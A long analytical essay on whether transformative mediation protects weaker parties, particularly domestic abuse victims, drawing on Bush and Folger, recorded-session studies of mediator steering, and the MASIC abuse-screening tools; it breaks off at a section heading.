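Bush and Folger disagree with the reformers about the remedy, but they say the critics are "probably right" about the risks of mediation as most mediators practise it. They know of no substantial research showing that mediated agreements are fair when the parties are unequal, and they cite a study of small claims in which members of racial minorities more often than not did worse in mediation than in court. They also think pressure to settle often overrides good intentions, because the courts and agencies that use mediators want to dispose of cases quickly.

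They start with information. A judge can demand evidence and test it, but a mediator has to work with what the parties choose to reveal. If Martin has hidden a savings account, a mediator who helps Claire get half will be dividing the wrong total. Stulberg has also warned that efforts to inform both parties can give the stronger one a further advantage. Claire's bank statements, for instance, would show Martin how long she could afford to fight.

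All this is true, but non-directive mediators are no better placed. Bush says in *Self-Determination, Needs Satisfaction and Moral Growth*, a law review article from 2024–25, that transformative mediators ask questions only to check what the parties want to do next, not to probe for information. A mediator working this way won't find the hidden account either, and won't ask for the documents that might expose it. The lack of evidence shows that mediators cannot guarantee a fair result, but it doesn't show that Claire is better off negotiating without a pension statement.

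The next objection concerns bias. Bush and Folger argue that mediators find it easier to understand people who talk and reason as they do, and that most mediators come from majority groups. Standard procedures such as taking turns, sharing the time equally and discussing things calmly also favor people who are used to arguing that way, even when the mediator belongs to a minority. The mediator may therefore misjudge who needs help or what a fair result would be. Transformative mediators avoid part of this problem by dropping the procedures, but they still have to notice when a party is hesitating, and they can miss that if they misread the party's manner.

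Their third objection, which they take from Stulberg, is that a mediator who helps one party loses the trust of the other. Once Martin sees the mediator coaching Claire, he has reason to discount everything the mediator says, including questions about his own proposals. Too little help leaves the imbalance in place, and too much makes Martin leave. This is plausible, though Bush and Folger offer no data on how often stronger parties react this way. They also treat the end of the mediation as a failure, but whether it is one depends on what happens next. If Martin walks out because the mediator asked for his pension statement, Claire has probably gained if the case goes to a judge who can order him to produce it, but she has lost if she then signs whatever he puts in front of her at home.

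Bush and Folger's best objection is about retaliation. They imagine a minority employee who accuses a white manager of discrimination. The mediator skillfully balances power and gets him a fair agreement that he could not have won alone. Then both go back to work, where the manager may ignore the agreement or find ways to make it worthless. The employee may also have had a good reason to keep quiet, because he expected the manager to punish him, until the mediator's help persuaded him to speak up. The mediator won't be there when the punishment comes. Bush and Folger quote a labor mediator, Howard Bellman, who explained his strict neutrality by saying that after the mediation the lion is still a lion and the lamb still a lamb. He saw it as his job to "make the lion-lamb relationship clear to the lamb".

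Anyone who wants mediators to do more for Claire has to address the risk that more help would make her less safe. For example, a mediator might coax her into asking for half the pension, and Martin might hit her when he next collects the children.

### Supporting the party's own decision

Bush and Folger propose instead that the mediator's job is "to support, and never supplant" the parties' decisions about both procedure and outcome. The mediator sets no ground rules, listens for any hesitation and, if Claire wants, helps her say what is worrying her. Her decision then stands, and the mediator supports her if she decides to leave.

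Bush and Folger return to the lion and the lamb to explain how supporting a party's choices differs from protecting him. If the lamb prefers to speak quietly, the mediator never urges him to roar or roars for him. If he chooses to roar, the mediator fully supports him. If he decides that he cannot get justice from the lion in mediation, the mediator supports him in leaving to seek it elsewhere. Bush and Folger conclude that the risk of injustice in an individual case is "slight", since the weaker party can speak up, hold back or leave.

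This view has much in its favour. Claire has lived with Martin for years and the mediator has known him for an hour, so she probably knows better what will provoke him. If he has made most of her decisions, a mediator who decides that she must have the pension repeats that pattern, though with kinder motives. Bush argues that such outside control reinforces people's weakness. He and Folger also think that justice means more when a person demands it herself and the other party grants it voluntarily. If Claire tells Martin in her own words that she wants the school nights, she may hold on to them more firmly than if the mediator had got them for her.

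But support can embolden people too. If transformative mediation empowers Claire as intended, she will take her new confidence home to Martin. Bush and Folger criticize power-balancing because it encourages people to take stands in an artificial environment that they can't sustain outside it. A room with an attentive and sympathetic listener is also artificial. Bush and Folger could reply that in transformative mediation Claire chose the risk herself. Her choice affects who is responsible for what follows, but it doesn't restrain Martin.

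Bellman's remark also fits their approach less well than it first appears. He wanted the lamb to understand the lion, which might mean telling a party unwelcome facts, much as Stulberg's agent of reality would. A transformative mediator instead reflects the lamb's view back to him. If Claire wrongly believes that Martin will keep his promise to pay for the house, the mediator will help her express that belief clearly but will not challenge it.

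### Whether the weaker party can leave

Bush and Folger see the ability to leave mediation as the weaker party's ultimate defense against injustice. Claire always has this ability in a narrow sense, because the mediator cannot make her sign, but how much it protects her depends on what alternatives she has.

Suppose that Martin pays the rent. If Claire leaves mediation without an agreement, he may stop paying, and she may have to choose between his terms and losing the house. Or suppose that he has plenty of money for a lawyer and she has none, so that leaving means a hearing only he can afford. Martin is also free to leave, and this freedom is worth more to him because he can bear the consequences. He can even use it as a threat. A mediator who supports both parents' freedom to leave equally is supporting something that already favors Martin.

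Martin would also see Claire leave, and if he would punish her for refusing one proposal, he has at least as much reason to punish her for abandoning the whole negotiation. Bush and Folger would not press her to roar, since that may be dangerous, but walking out can be dangerous for the same reason.

Bush and Folger allow that public benefits could justify compulsory mediation, but they can't rely too heavily on that idea while also treating the freedom to leave as the main protection. A parent has much less of that freedom when a court orders the mediation and the mediator reports to the judge.

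In a footnote, Bush and Folger do discuss one remedy, proposed by the legal scholar Nancy Welsh. Mediation would always be voluntary, and weaker parties would have a cooling-off period after signing in which they could cancel the agreement. Bush and Folger think the idea is clever, but they note that nobody has seriously taken it up and that it would help only people who discover the unfairness quickly. It would help someone the mediator had rushed or confused more than someone who was frightened, because the other party would know who had cancelled. Even so, a few weeks might give Claire time to see a lawyer without Martin.

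Her freedom to refuse depends mainly on things that mediators cannot give her, such as rent money, legal advice and a hearing date that Martin can't delay. A temporary order requiring him to keep paying for the house would do more to help her use her right to leave the mediation than any amount of support in the session.

### Prudent silence and coerced silence

Bush and Folger think a weaker party who stops pushing is being prudent, and that the mediator should respect the party's own judgment about what is safe. Feminist critics would see the same silence as coerced. In a case of abuse, both can be right. Claire keeps quiet because Martin will hurt her if she speaks, and keeping quiet is wise as long as that remains true.

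Mediators can respect Claire's silence without helping to turn it into an agreement that a court may later treat as her free choice. Her silence is sensible in the way that handing a wallet to a robber is sensible. A bystander should not urge the victim to fight, but should not sign a statement that the wallet was a gift either. Bush and Folger argue well that a mediator should not press Claire to speak, but they say much less about why the mediator should help to produce the agreement.

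A mediator also probably could not recognize coerced silence by watching for hesitation. Someone who has learned to comply at once may not hesitate at all, and Claire would have a better chance to explain herself in private than in front of Martin. Bush, however, lists separate meetings among the standard facilitative practices, and he says most or all of these practices intrude on self-determination. He has in mind mediators who use separate meetings to extract concessions. His criticism seems much weaker when a mediator uses them to find out whether someone is afraid.

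The transformative account of weakness raises a further problem. Bush and Pope (2002), in *Changing the Quality of Conflict Interaction*, measure a party's weakness against how that person was before the conflict. Their example is Jim and Susan Ellis, fictional siblings based on many real clients, who are fighting over their dying father's business. Susan starts to doubt her abilities, and Jim wonders whether he really knows his own managers. Each is ashamed of how harshly they have come to see the other. Both had been capable people who got on reasonably well, so a better conversation could plausibly restore what they lost in the conflict.

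If Martin has controlled Claire throughout their marriage, there may be no such earlier state to restore. She may even be stronger during the dispute than she has been for years, since she has left him. Fischer and colleagues argue that much abuse does not grow out of conflict, and a theory of how conflict weakens people will not explain a weakness that has another cause. Bush and Pope say that no theory of conflict is definitive, and that choosing between theories involves ideological belief as well as evidence. One rival theory they acknowledge, which treats conflicts as struggles over domination, describes an abusive marriage better than theirs does.

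Bush's recent article helps explain why transformative mediators are so reluctant to override a party. He argues that most facilitative mediators see self-determination as a means of satisfying people's needs, so they may set it aside when people choose badly. Transformative mediators see it as an essential part of moral growth, by which he means acting with regard for oneself and the other person, so they hold to it even at the expense of other important values.

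To show how deep this capacity goes, he quotes Viktor Frankl, who survived the Nazi concentration camps and wrote that prisoners could still decide each day whether to surrender their inner freedom. The example weakens his position in cases of abuse, because if a prisoner in a camp can exercise self-determination, then it is compatible with almost complete domination by someone else. Nobody would uphold a contract signed in the camp on the grounds that the prisoner had inner freedom. In the general American standards for mediators, self-determination has the narrower meaning of a voluntary and uncoerced decision. Claire might have the inner freedom Frankl described and still be coerced into her agreement with Martin, which would make the agreement illegitimate.

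Bush also gives an argument for the other side. He holds that regard for oneself or another person must be freely chosen, because forced regard is not genuine. He is thinking of mediators who push the parties to sympathize with each other, but the reasoning applies equally to a husband who forces his wife to consider his wishes. If Claire gives Martin the school week because she is afraid of him, a transformative mediator has no reason to count it as recognition or moral growth.

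### Restraint or refusal

Bush and Folger conclude that because a mediator cannot protect Claire at home, the mediator should not encourage her to take risks in the session. That conclusion follows, but it doesn't establish that the session should go ahead. Someone responsible for Claire's safety would keep her away from the person who might harm her, rather than spend long on whether she should assert herself.

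Bush has argued that courts can provide protection that mediation cannot, and he and Folger advise people whose main commitment is to social justice to work for the disadvantaged in court or in politics. By their reasoning, a case in which one party needs protection should go to someone who can provide it. Their argument for restraint is strongest when the weaker party is confused, shy or worn down by the dispute, because an attentive mediator might help her and she can safely act on what she decides. It is weaker when she lacks information, which a mediator can often tell her how to get. When she is afraid of the other party, the same argument is mostly a reason to refuse the case.

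Refusing to mediate also has drawbacks. Like a legal ban on mediating abuse cases, it may leave Claire to negotiate with Martin alone. If she goes to court instead, a judge can make an order that the police will enforce, but the judge won't be present when Martin collects the children either. If Martin learns that the case ended after Claire spoke privately to the mediator, he may guess what she said. A mediator who declines therefore has to consider where Claire will go next and what Martin will hear about the refusal.

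### Evidence from the workplace

Bush and Folger's evidence that transformative mediation treats weaker parties fairly comes largely from the United States Postal Service. Its REDRESS program, for disputes between employees and managers, used only transformative mediation. Bush says about 3,000 mediators trained for it, beginning in 1997. The program's designers hoped to make the whole workplace more civil. Researchers found that both employees and managers thought the outcomes were fair. Bush and Folger add that people reach agreement about as often in transformative mediation as in facilitative mediation.

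They cite these perceptions to support their claim that transformative mediators are likely to avoid unfair outcomes even when the parties are unequal. Earlier in the same article, though, they criticize mediation research for measuring what people think of their agreements instead of whether the terms were fair. One of their examples is the Postal Service research, which showed that employees and managers were about equally satisfied but gave no evidence of what they had agreed to. That criticism is sound, and it also applies to their own use of the research.

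A postal worker's position also differs from an abused mother's. A manager can retaliate, as Bush and Folger's own example shows, but he has superiors who can discipline him and colleagues who may notice. He and the employee usually live apart and have no children together. An abusive former partner may know where the mother sleeps, control her money and see her alone several times a week when the children change homes. The positive findings from the Postal Service suggest that many people in unequal jobs like being heard without a mediator directing them, but they are very little evidence that mediation between an abuser and a victim is safe.

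Transformative mediators have some evidence from families. Dan Simon, who writes the blog of the Institute for the Study of Conflict Transformation, reported in *Mediation Study Bolsters Transformative Claims* (2015) on research by Maryland's courts into parenting disputes. By his account, it strongly supported the view that methods consistent with the transformative approach do more than others to bring lasting improvement. Parenting disputes are closer to Claire's situation than a dispute at a post office. But better relations between separated parents in general don't show that the minority who are frightened of each other are safe.

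### What transformative mediators do about abuse

Bush and Folger's 2012 article deals with inequalities of wealth, race, sex and position, but not domestic abuse. Simon's posts are mostly about allowing people to express conflict freely. In one, Simon argues that name-calling can be a healthy part of mediation, and in another, Simon defends letting the parties interrupt each other. This may be good advice for two parents who are equally willing to express their anger, but an abuser's insult may carry a threat to the victim that the mediator doesn't notice.

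The Institute for the Study of Conflict Transformation has nonetheless offered a course with Kristy Paranica, *Domestic Violence & Transformative Practice*, to help family mediators identify and address domestic violence. It covers what domestic violence is, how to use a screening tool, how to end a mediation safely and how to plan for someone's safety. Participants also role-play mediations in which domestic violence is an issue, which suggests that the institute does not expect mediators to turn away every such case.

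Much of this is consistent with the theory. A mediator whose task is to support people's choices has reason to ask whether someone is making those choices under threat. Bush's view that forced regard is not genuine also supports asking. Safety planning can fit the theory too, since the mediator can help Claire, without telling her what to decide, think through what she wants to do if Martin becomes dangerous. Helping her end the session safely supports her right of exit while taking account of the risk.

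Screening is harder to reconcile with Bush's account of the method. A mediator using a screening tool brings their own questions, some of which may be about violence that neither parent has mentioned. Transformative mediators normally let the parties decide what to discuss. They could say that screening comes before the mediation, so the usual rules don't apply yet. That is reasonable, but it means accepting that someone other than the parties has to judge whether their conversation should take place.

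The clearest conflict arises when Claire wants to continue and the mediator thinks it too dangerous. Continuing may help Martin get an agreement through fear, while stopping overrides her decision. Fear may sometimes have taken that decision away from her already. But a woman who is afraid of her husband may also have thought carefully about mediation and concluded that it is her least dangerous choice. A mediator who ends the session over her objection is protecting her, and runs the same risk of being wrong that Bush and Folger see in every other form of protection.

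## What field studies of mediators show

Reformers expect the stronger party to win if a mediator does nothing about a power imbalance, and Bush and Folger expect no better result if the mediator tries to correct it. Researchers could test both expectations by watching mediators at work, but for years few did. Kelly reviewed the first decade of mediation research in 1996 and, according to *Family mediation* (2010), emphasized how little attention researchers had paid to the mediation process or its effect on outcomes.

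### Power-balancing in 73 community cases

An early exception is *Power Balancing in Mediation* (1990), for which Ippolito and Pruitt transcribed and coded 73 actual cases from two community dispute centers in New York State. Coding means sorting what people say and do into categories, such as a mediator criticizing a disputant, so that researchers can count each kind of behavior and see which results go with it. Ippolito and Pruitt used it to examine how differences in power between the disputants related to the mediators' responses and to the agreements.

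The mediators tried to correct imbalances. They encouraged the more passive disputant to take part, criticized aggressive ones, and put embarrassing questions to people who argued a lot or stood firmly on principle. These efforts did not balance power. Even so, differences in power did not lead to unequal agreements, and women and members of minorities did not get unfair outcomes, contrary to what Ippolito and Pruitt had expected.

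These results are awkward for both camps. Bush and Folger can cite the failure of power-balancing, but they also accept that unequal parties risk unfair agreements, and there was no sign of unfairness in these cases. Grillo and Bryan would have predicted worse terms for the weaker side. The results may also be connected, because mediators had little inequality to remove if the agreements would have been fairly equal anyway.

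There are reasons not to rely heavily on the study. Mediators presumably intervene most when one person is being dominated, so the cases with the most help may also have been the hardest, which alone could make the help look useless. With 73 cases, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. An agreement can also be equal without being fair. If Martin demands the whole of a pension and Claire asks for the half she is entitled to, splitting the difference gives her a quarter.

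A transcript also records only words, so it would miss a threat like the husband's planned nose-scratch. Ippolito and Pruitt were interested in imbalances a mediator might be able to correct, and they noted the earlier view that mediation is unsuitable for disputes with greater imbalances. Their findings therefore apply more to a shy neighbor facing a loud one than to a woman facing a man who controls her.

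The study also included no non-directive mediators, since someone who criticizes one party and embarrasses another is plainly steering the discussion. It compares directive mediators who intervened more with those who intervened less, so it can't show how the same disputants would have fared with a mediator trained not to criticize or embarrass either party.

### Steering with a neutral manner

In *Selective Facilitation*, Greatbatch and Dingwall (1989) found a kind of steering that the parties might not notice. They had recordings of 45 sessions, covering 15 cases, from a long-established voluntary mediation service in Britain. Three mediators handled the cases, and the service's staff were all women and experienced social workers. Greatbatch and Dingwall used conversation analysis, which involves transcribing talk in great detail, down to pauses of a fraction of a second, and working out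 how each remark shapes the next. They published a close reading of about thirteen minutes from one case.

The couple, Paul and Hazel, had two children under five. Paul had moved in with his sister, and Hazel was still in the family home with the children. They had already agreed on custody, visits and child support, with little involvement from the mediator, but they disagreed about the house. Paul wanted to sell it and a second house they rented out so that he could buy somewhere to live. Hazel wanted to stay and perhaps take in lodgers.

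The mediator asked Paul whether he could live in the second house. He said it had tenants. She asked whether he could get them to leave, and when he said this was difficult, she asked again, suggesting that he might be able to if he needed the house as his home. He conceded that it was possible but still wanted to sell. She then asked whether he would consider one house each an equal split. He said the family home was worth more. She pointed out that Hazel's father had paid off the mortgage, which might entitle Hazel to a larger share, but Hazel declined to claim one for that reason.

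The mediator never explored what would happen if they sold both houses. When Paul worried that Hazel would not be able to afford to run the family home, and that this would affect the children, the mediator replied that "you're not proposing to take their home away", which was hard for him to contradict. The mediator then offered to write a summary for them and their lawyers, although Paul had not explicitly accepted the plan, and ended the session without proposing another. Paul said he had sometimes felt a solicitor would handle matters better. Hazel was afraid of what a solicitor would advise him to do, and would have liked to keep talking.

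Greatbatch and Dingwall call this selective facilitation. The mediator gives the parties many more chances to discuss the outcome she favors than the one she doesn't. They distinguish this from ordinary meeting management, such as keeping people on topic, which need not favor any outcome. They also distinguish formal from substantive neutrality. Each of the mediator's remarks was formally neutral, since she could have defended it as a question, a summary or a mere possibility, but together the remarks favored Hazel's solution.

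Greatbatch and Dingwall objected that this kind of influence is hard for clients to see, and that nobody holds the mediator to account for the goals she chooses. A colleague with other views about fathers or property could have used the same technique to help Paul. They did not think the mediator had behaved unethically. She had helped the person most people would regard as the weaker party, and had perhaps spared two small children a move. Nor did they claim that the couple would have reached a different result without her.

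The mediators in the sample regularly pressed for some options and against others. In another recorded session, which Dingwall had analyzed earlier, a mediator tried to talk one party out of making an offer that the other would have accepted, though such open obstruction was unusual. The sample covers only one service and three mediators, and Greatbatch and Dingwall wanted more recordings before saying how common selective facilitation was or how much it changed outcomes.

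Cobb and Rifkin (1991) also examined what people said in mediation sessions, and proposed treating neutrality as a practice in discourse. On this account, whether a mediator is neutral depends on how she talks to the parties, even if she sincerely believes she favors nobody. Hazel and Paul's mediator might have sincerely told an interviewer that she had only mentioned some possibilities. Greatbatch and Dingwall make a similar point about research methods. Studies of medical consultations had found participants' later accounts unreliable, partly because people describe themselves as competent.

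Transformative mediators reject the methods that Hazel and Paul's mediator used, but they still have to choose which remarks to reflect back. A mediator who repeats Claire's concession but leaves out her remark about where the children sleep better pushes her toward giving way. Only recordings could show whether mediators reliably repeat both kinds of remark over an hour of talk.

### How accounts of violence disappear

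Steering helped Hazel, but it can also turn the conversation away from someone's account of violence. In *The Domestication of Violence in Mediation*, Cobb (1997) analyzed 30 sessions that researchers taped in 1990 at five community centers in New England. Thirteen were family conflicts, four concerned schools, and the rest were disputes between neighbors or about money. Courts had referred 26 of them. At the largest program, the assistant director went through the court's list in the morning and picked cases that looked suitable. One director told Cobb he relied on experience and gut instinct to decide.

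Cobb found what she called violence stories in 22 of the 30 cases. In such a story, the speaker describes a source of harm and an injury, recalls being unable to make anyone listen, and tells of trying to stop the pain or fear. If the parties and mediators continued to treat the violence as a wrong, the session might end in an apology or in terms that protected the victim. But in 18 of the 22 cases, they turned it into a matter of what each person needed, and Cobb counted the story as "domesticated".

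A court sent one mother to mediation over a damaged window screen. She said that a 15-year-old boy had broken into her house at midnight to see her daughter. She had already obtained a restraining order against him. Some of her allegations involved demons and the drinking of blood, and she complained that neither the school nor the police would listen. By the end of the session, everyone was discussing the $32.34 repair cost, and the mediators had never taken up the rest of what she said.

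The seriousness of the violence made no difference. Stories of rape, beatings and threats of murder stopped being treated as accounts of a wrong, just as complaints about loud music and thrown eggs did. In four cases, none of them a dispute between partners, the wrong was still recognized. The victims were a school bus driver shoved by a ten-year-old, a doctor assaulted by a man, a property owner in dispute with some teenagers, and a father who had gone to the hospital after a shouting match with his daughter's boyfriend.

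Cobb's definition of violence is so broad that the figure of 18 out of 22 cannot be read as an estimate of how often mediators overlook partner abuse. One of her domesticated cases concerned a girl of 15 whose adoptive parents sent her to bed at 8:30 on weeknights and would not let her go to a cast party. The girl compared their treatment of her with her biological parents' abuse, but most people would not call a strict bedtime violence. When her claim to have rights came up, one mediator told her that "everything's dealing". The figure does show that mediators could turn both grave and trivial accusations into bargaining in the same session format.

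Restraining orders are a better test, because in those cases a victim had already sought protection from a court. Eight of the 18 domesticated cases had such orders in the background. In one, the order was lifted, and in the other seven the agreement did not address it. Those seven omissions did not necessarily leave victims unprotected, since an order can stay in force even if an agreement on another matter doesn't mention it. But the outcomes suggest that mediators treated a victim's need for court protection as irrelevant to whether she could bargain freely.

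Greatbatch and Dingwall traced steering to the outcome a mediator favors, while Cobb traced it to the format of mediation. In a typical opening statement, the mediator promises each side a turn, describes both as responsible for the solution and presents an agreement as the way to end their problems. A person who then says "he attacked me" is asking for something the format doesn't provide for. If Cobb is right, choosing fairer mediators would not help much, because the format constrains them too.

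All 15 mediators and program directors Cobb interviewed said empowerment was the most significant result of their work. They probably used the word more loosely than Bush and Folger do. They were not practising transformative mediation, since they set rules about turns, directed the questions and aimed for agreements. Some of Cobb's criticism, like some of Grillo's, therefore does not apply to transformative mediation. Cobb was still suspicious of it, and cited Bush and Folger when she described an ideal of healing and reconciliation that leaves no room for victims and wrongdoers.

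### Hints that mediators don't follow up

Mediators don't always hear a clear accusation. In *The Marginalization of Domestic Violence in Divorce Mediation* (1999), Greatbatch and Dingwall examined how allegations of violence come up in family sessions. The mediators treated violence as a side issue, which was easy to do because the victims had often raised it in words that could suggest it was minor or that they were not seriously accusing anyone.

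Someone may also use this wording to speak indirectly, because the subject is delicate or because she wants to find out whether it would be safe to say more. If so, the mediator's response to the hint matters a great deal, because if the mediator quickly returns to the timetable, she will conclude that she can't raise the subject there.

Suppose Claire says that Martin "can get a bit worked up" when she is late. A settlement-minded mediator might suggest a fifteen-minute grace period. A transformative mediator might repeat her words, which gives her a better opportunity to continue. But the mediator would be repeating the mild version in front of Martin, and Claire may decide she has already said too much. Following her lead works badly when she is waiting to see whether anyone will ask about her hint.

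*Screening for Domestic Violence in Family Mediation* (Morris, 2015) uses recordings of English mediations to examine whether mediators look for domestic abuse and how they manage it when they find it. Morris recorded intake and joint meetings from a convenience sample, meaning cases that were available and whose participants were willing. At intake, mediators explain the process and are supposed to see each client alone to assess whether mediation is suitable. Morris analyzed 15 intake meetings in which a client alleged or implied domestic violence, and the joint meetings of 11 couples. Abuse was apparent in seven couples' joint meetings.

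Morris sorted the behavior under eight headings from the Duluth model, an American account of abuse as a means of power and control. They include threats, intimidation, isolation, economic abuse and using the children. Clients alleged or displayed conduct that included laying down rules, restricting the agenda and offering to compromise only on one's own terms. That last tactic would be hard to spot in a session because it sounds like willingness to negotiate. One drawback of the headings is that they also cover not listening, which most divorcing people do at times.

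Mediators responded to disclosures of abuse with questions, summaries, silence and empathy, and they also moved the conversation to the future or to the children. Grillo had complained about this preference for the future. Changing the subject can be kind to someone who regrets having spoken, but it can also end the only discussion of abuse that the couple will have in front of a third person.

English mediators learn some of these habits in training. Morris describes 17 techniques that National Family Mediation, a network of mediation services, teaches its mediators. They include power-balancing, remaining impartial, focusing on the future and "mutualising", which means presenting one party's concern as something both parties share. A mediator who mutualises Claire's fear of Martin, for example, presents it as a problem they both have with handovers. These mediators are therefore directive,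 even though they leave the decision to the parties.

### What mediators and survivors report

Recordings show mediators letting the subject of abuse drop, but not what the mediators were thinking. For *Negotiating violence in family law mediation* (2021), Behounek and Hughes Miller observed mediation training and divorce mediations, and interviewed 30 practising mediators. The mediators commonly described themselves as professionals who could identify partner violence and mediate appropriately where it was present. In practice, they sometimes discounted its seriousness when assessing a case, because they wanted the mediation to succeed. They also handled power imbalances differently from case to case, which let them present themselves as impartial but put the fairness of the mediation at risk.

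In an earlier dissertation, *Mediated Relationships* (2015), Behounek found that the mediators followed a formula called PEACE, which stands for parenting plan, equitable distribution of property, alimony, child support and everything else. They worked through these in order and tried to divide assets and care of the children equally. Violence had no heading of its own, so a parent who wanted to discuss it had to fit it in somewhere. Behounek also found that mediators conflated power and violence and had no clear protocol for either. The mediators reported feeling unsure, and often afraid, about cases involving partner violence.

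The confidence described in the article is compatible with the fear described in the dissertation. Mediators may believe that their profession has the necessary skills and still dread using them in a particular case. This combination is risky for the weaker party, because a mediator who is expected to cope has a reason to decide that the violence isn't serious.

This research gives some support to Bush and Folger's complaint about settlement pressure. A mediator who does not count an agreement as success has less reason to play down a report of violence. But none of the mediators in the ethnography was non-directive in practice. They claimed to be unbiased while following a fixed agenda that favored a particular outcome, an equal split.

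American court programs seem not to have kept most abuse cases away from mediators. According to *Mediating when domestic violence is a factor*, which draws on a national survey of court-based divorce mediation, violence was a factor in at least half of cases, and programs excluded only about 5% of all cases over safety or power imbalance. On those figures, at least nine in ten cases involving violence went ahead. The programs relied instead on changing how they mediated.

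Law (2014), in *Mediator Strategies When Working With Child-Custody and Divorce Cases*, asked ten family mediators in Oregon which changes they made. All ten used shuttle mediation, in which the parties stay in separate rooms and the mediator moves between them. Only a few said they openly named problematic behavior. One likely reason is that using separate rooms treats both parents the same, while telling Martin that he is bullying Claire visibly takes her side. The mediators thought their techniques worked in the situations they described, but Law did not test whether they did.

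Law also described a case from an internship at a court program. The mother had ticked the box for domestic violence on the intake form. The two mediators saw the father first, and he was cheerful and gave no sign of anything wrong. The mother was frightened and in tears, but determined to mediate in the same room as him. Law did not feel equipped to handle the case, and an experienced colleague took over. If the mediators had met only the father, or met the couple together, they might have formed a very different impression.

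Mediators can report only the signs of abuse they notice, so it helps to ask survivors too. In *Mediator and Survivor Perspectives on Screening for Intimate Partner Abuse*, Bingham, Beldin and Dendinger (2014) used in-depth interviews and a focus group to compare how family mediators and domestic violence survivors in Nebraska saw screening, the private questioning meant to find abuse before mediation starts. The groups agreed on some things, but mediators paid less attention to several concerns that were central for survivors.

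Bingham and colleagues did not observe sessions, so we cannot tell from their work whether the Nebraska mediators were directive. Their work is evidence against relying on a mediator's own sense of whether the questioning went well. But their method reaches only people who have come to see themselves as survivors and are willing to talk to researchers, so a woman still living by her former husband's rules is unlikely to take part.

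### The missing comparison

This research explains how abuse can go unrecognized even with a well-meaning professional in the room. A woman hints at abuse, the mediator moves on, and the agreement records a dispute about handovers. The research can't establish whether she would have been safer with someone else. Hazel might have kept the house without any help. The mother with the broken window screen might have got nothing more from a judge, and might have put her daughter at greater risk by pressing the matter. To find out, researchers would have to send similar couples through different processes and track what happened to them over the following months.

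The studies also provide little evidence for or against transformative mediation. Most of the recorded mediators claimed to be neutral but steered the parties anyway, so it would be unfair to blame a non-directive approach for what they did. But Bush and Folger can't assume that their own mediators behave as the theory describes, since the mediators in these studies also thought well of their practice. Even if their mediators do follow the theory, one who waits for Claire to raise the subject in front of Martin may find that she never does.

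## How screening for abuse works and what it misses

A mediator who notices Claire giving way could ask her, "Did he hit you?", but she can't safely say yes with Martin in the room. A no would therefore be reassuring but mean very little. If she does say yes, Martin may deny it, and the mediator will have no way to tell who is being truthful and will have put her at risk of retaliation.

It would be a poor question even in private, because Martin may have choked Claire, pinned her down or threatened to have the children taken away without ever hitting her. Research on marital therapy shows that answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Ballard and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which 6% of wives mentioned violence when they reported their main marital problems at intake. In separate interviews that asked directly about physical abuse or violence, 44% of wives reported it,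 and 53% reported it when given a list of specific acts. Couples who had not mentioned violence at first often said that it was irregular or that they had come for help with something else.

Screening tools for mediators therefore start with a private interview and ask about particular acts.

### The interview

Researchers at Indiana University and the University of Arizona published a screening tool, the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC), in 2010. Pokman, Rossi and colleagues examined its reliability and validity in *Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns (MASIC)* (2014). *Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns Version 4 (MASIC-4)*, by Holtzworth-Munroe, Beck and Applegate (2020), is a ten-page script that advises checking court and police records first, if possible, and seeing each parent alone on a different day from the negotiations.

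The interviewer begins by asking what brings the parent to mediation and what they hope to get from it. The interviewer then asks who ended the relationship, whether the couple still live together, whether there have been protective orders and whether either of them has weapons.

Most of the interview concerns what the other parent has done. For each act, the interviewer asks whether it ever happened and then whether it happened in the past 12 months. The early questions would suit Claire's case well because they cover whether Martin tried to control her money, withheld financial information from her, or interfered with her work or her contact with family. One is about threatening gestures or faces, and might reveal the kind of private signal that Fischer and colleagues found in abusive couples. Later questions cover threats to kill, strangling, forced sex and stalking. The interviewer explains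 that the questions concern things done in anger or to frighten or hurt, not as a joke.

The interviewer then asks about fear of physical harm and about injuries, from a scratch to permanent damage. The original MASIC also recorded how often each act had happened in the past year. In the 2020 version, the interviewer asks whether the behavior has recently become more frequent or more serious, and asks again about the period since any recent separation. These questions matter because a parent whose former partner is becoming more dangerous may have suffered fewer acts in total than someone whose abuse ended years ago.

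The last questions are about the mediation itself. The interviewer asks Claire whether she is comfortable mediating with Martin, what would make her more comfortable, and whether she would prefer the same room or a different one. The interviewer also asks whether she is afraid that he will harm her, during the session or after it, because of what she says there. Bush and Folger warn that a mediator who encourages a weaker party to speak up may expose that party to retaliation. With this question, the mediator can find out about that risk before anyone encourages Claire to speak up.

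### From answers to a decision

Many mediators don't have time for a full interview. Rossi, Applegate and colleagues (2023) introduced two versions of a shorter form, the MASIC-S, in *Intimate partner violence screening for separating or divorcing parents*. *Comprehensive Guidance for Using the Mediator's Assessment of Safety Issues and Concerns-Short*, by Applegate, explains how to use it. The form has 20 questions, four more if the parent answers yes to any of them, and three at the end about the mediation. Another five are optional.

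The highest possible score is 24. Physical violence accounts for up to eight points, half of them for severe acts, and coercive control for up to five. Threats of severe violence can add three points. Sexual violence, stalking and fear can each add two, and injury and recent or increasing abuse can each add one. If a parent truly cannot answer a question, the screener scores it as a yes. The recommendation depends on the total and on whether the parent reports current fear or a severe or permanent injury.

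| Score | Current fear, or severe or permanent injury? | What the guidance recommends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No | A joint session in person is possible |
| 1–2 | No | A joint session in person may be unsuitable, so the screener should use judgment |
| 3 or more | No | Generally no joint session in person |
| 1–9 | Yes | Strongly advises against a joint session in person |
| 10 or more | Yes | Refer the parent to a domestic violence advocate, then consider whether any form of mediation is safe |

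Suppose Claire answers yes to three of the questions about coercive control, reports no violence and says she is not afraid. Her score of three is enough for the guidance to recommend keeping her and Martin out of the same room. If she said instead that she is afraid of him now, the recommendation would be stronger. But no score would exclude her from mediation. The screener decides, using both parents' answers and whatever else is known about the case. Maricopa County Superior Court's *The A-Z's of Mediating* likewise tells mediators to use screening measures to supplement their professional judgment, not replace it.

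If the case goes ahead, the screener can change the process in several ways. The parents might mediate in separate rooms or by video, with the mediator moving between them. The parent at greater risk can arrive second and leave first, so that the other parent cannot wait for them in the car park. A lawyer, supporter or advocate can attend. For remote interviews, Applegate suggests headphones and a code phrase, such as "I feel faint", to signal that someone else has come into the room.

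Refusing a case needs just as much care. Applegate advises screeners never to suggest that they are refusing because of something one parent disclosed. They can say that mediation doesn't work for every case and that these parents would do better to have a court decide. They should tell the court only whether mediation is suitable and in what form. Following this advice makes Martin less likely to blame Claire for the refusal, but he may still guess the reason.

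### Why the short form leaves out insults

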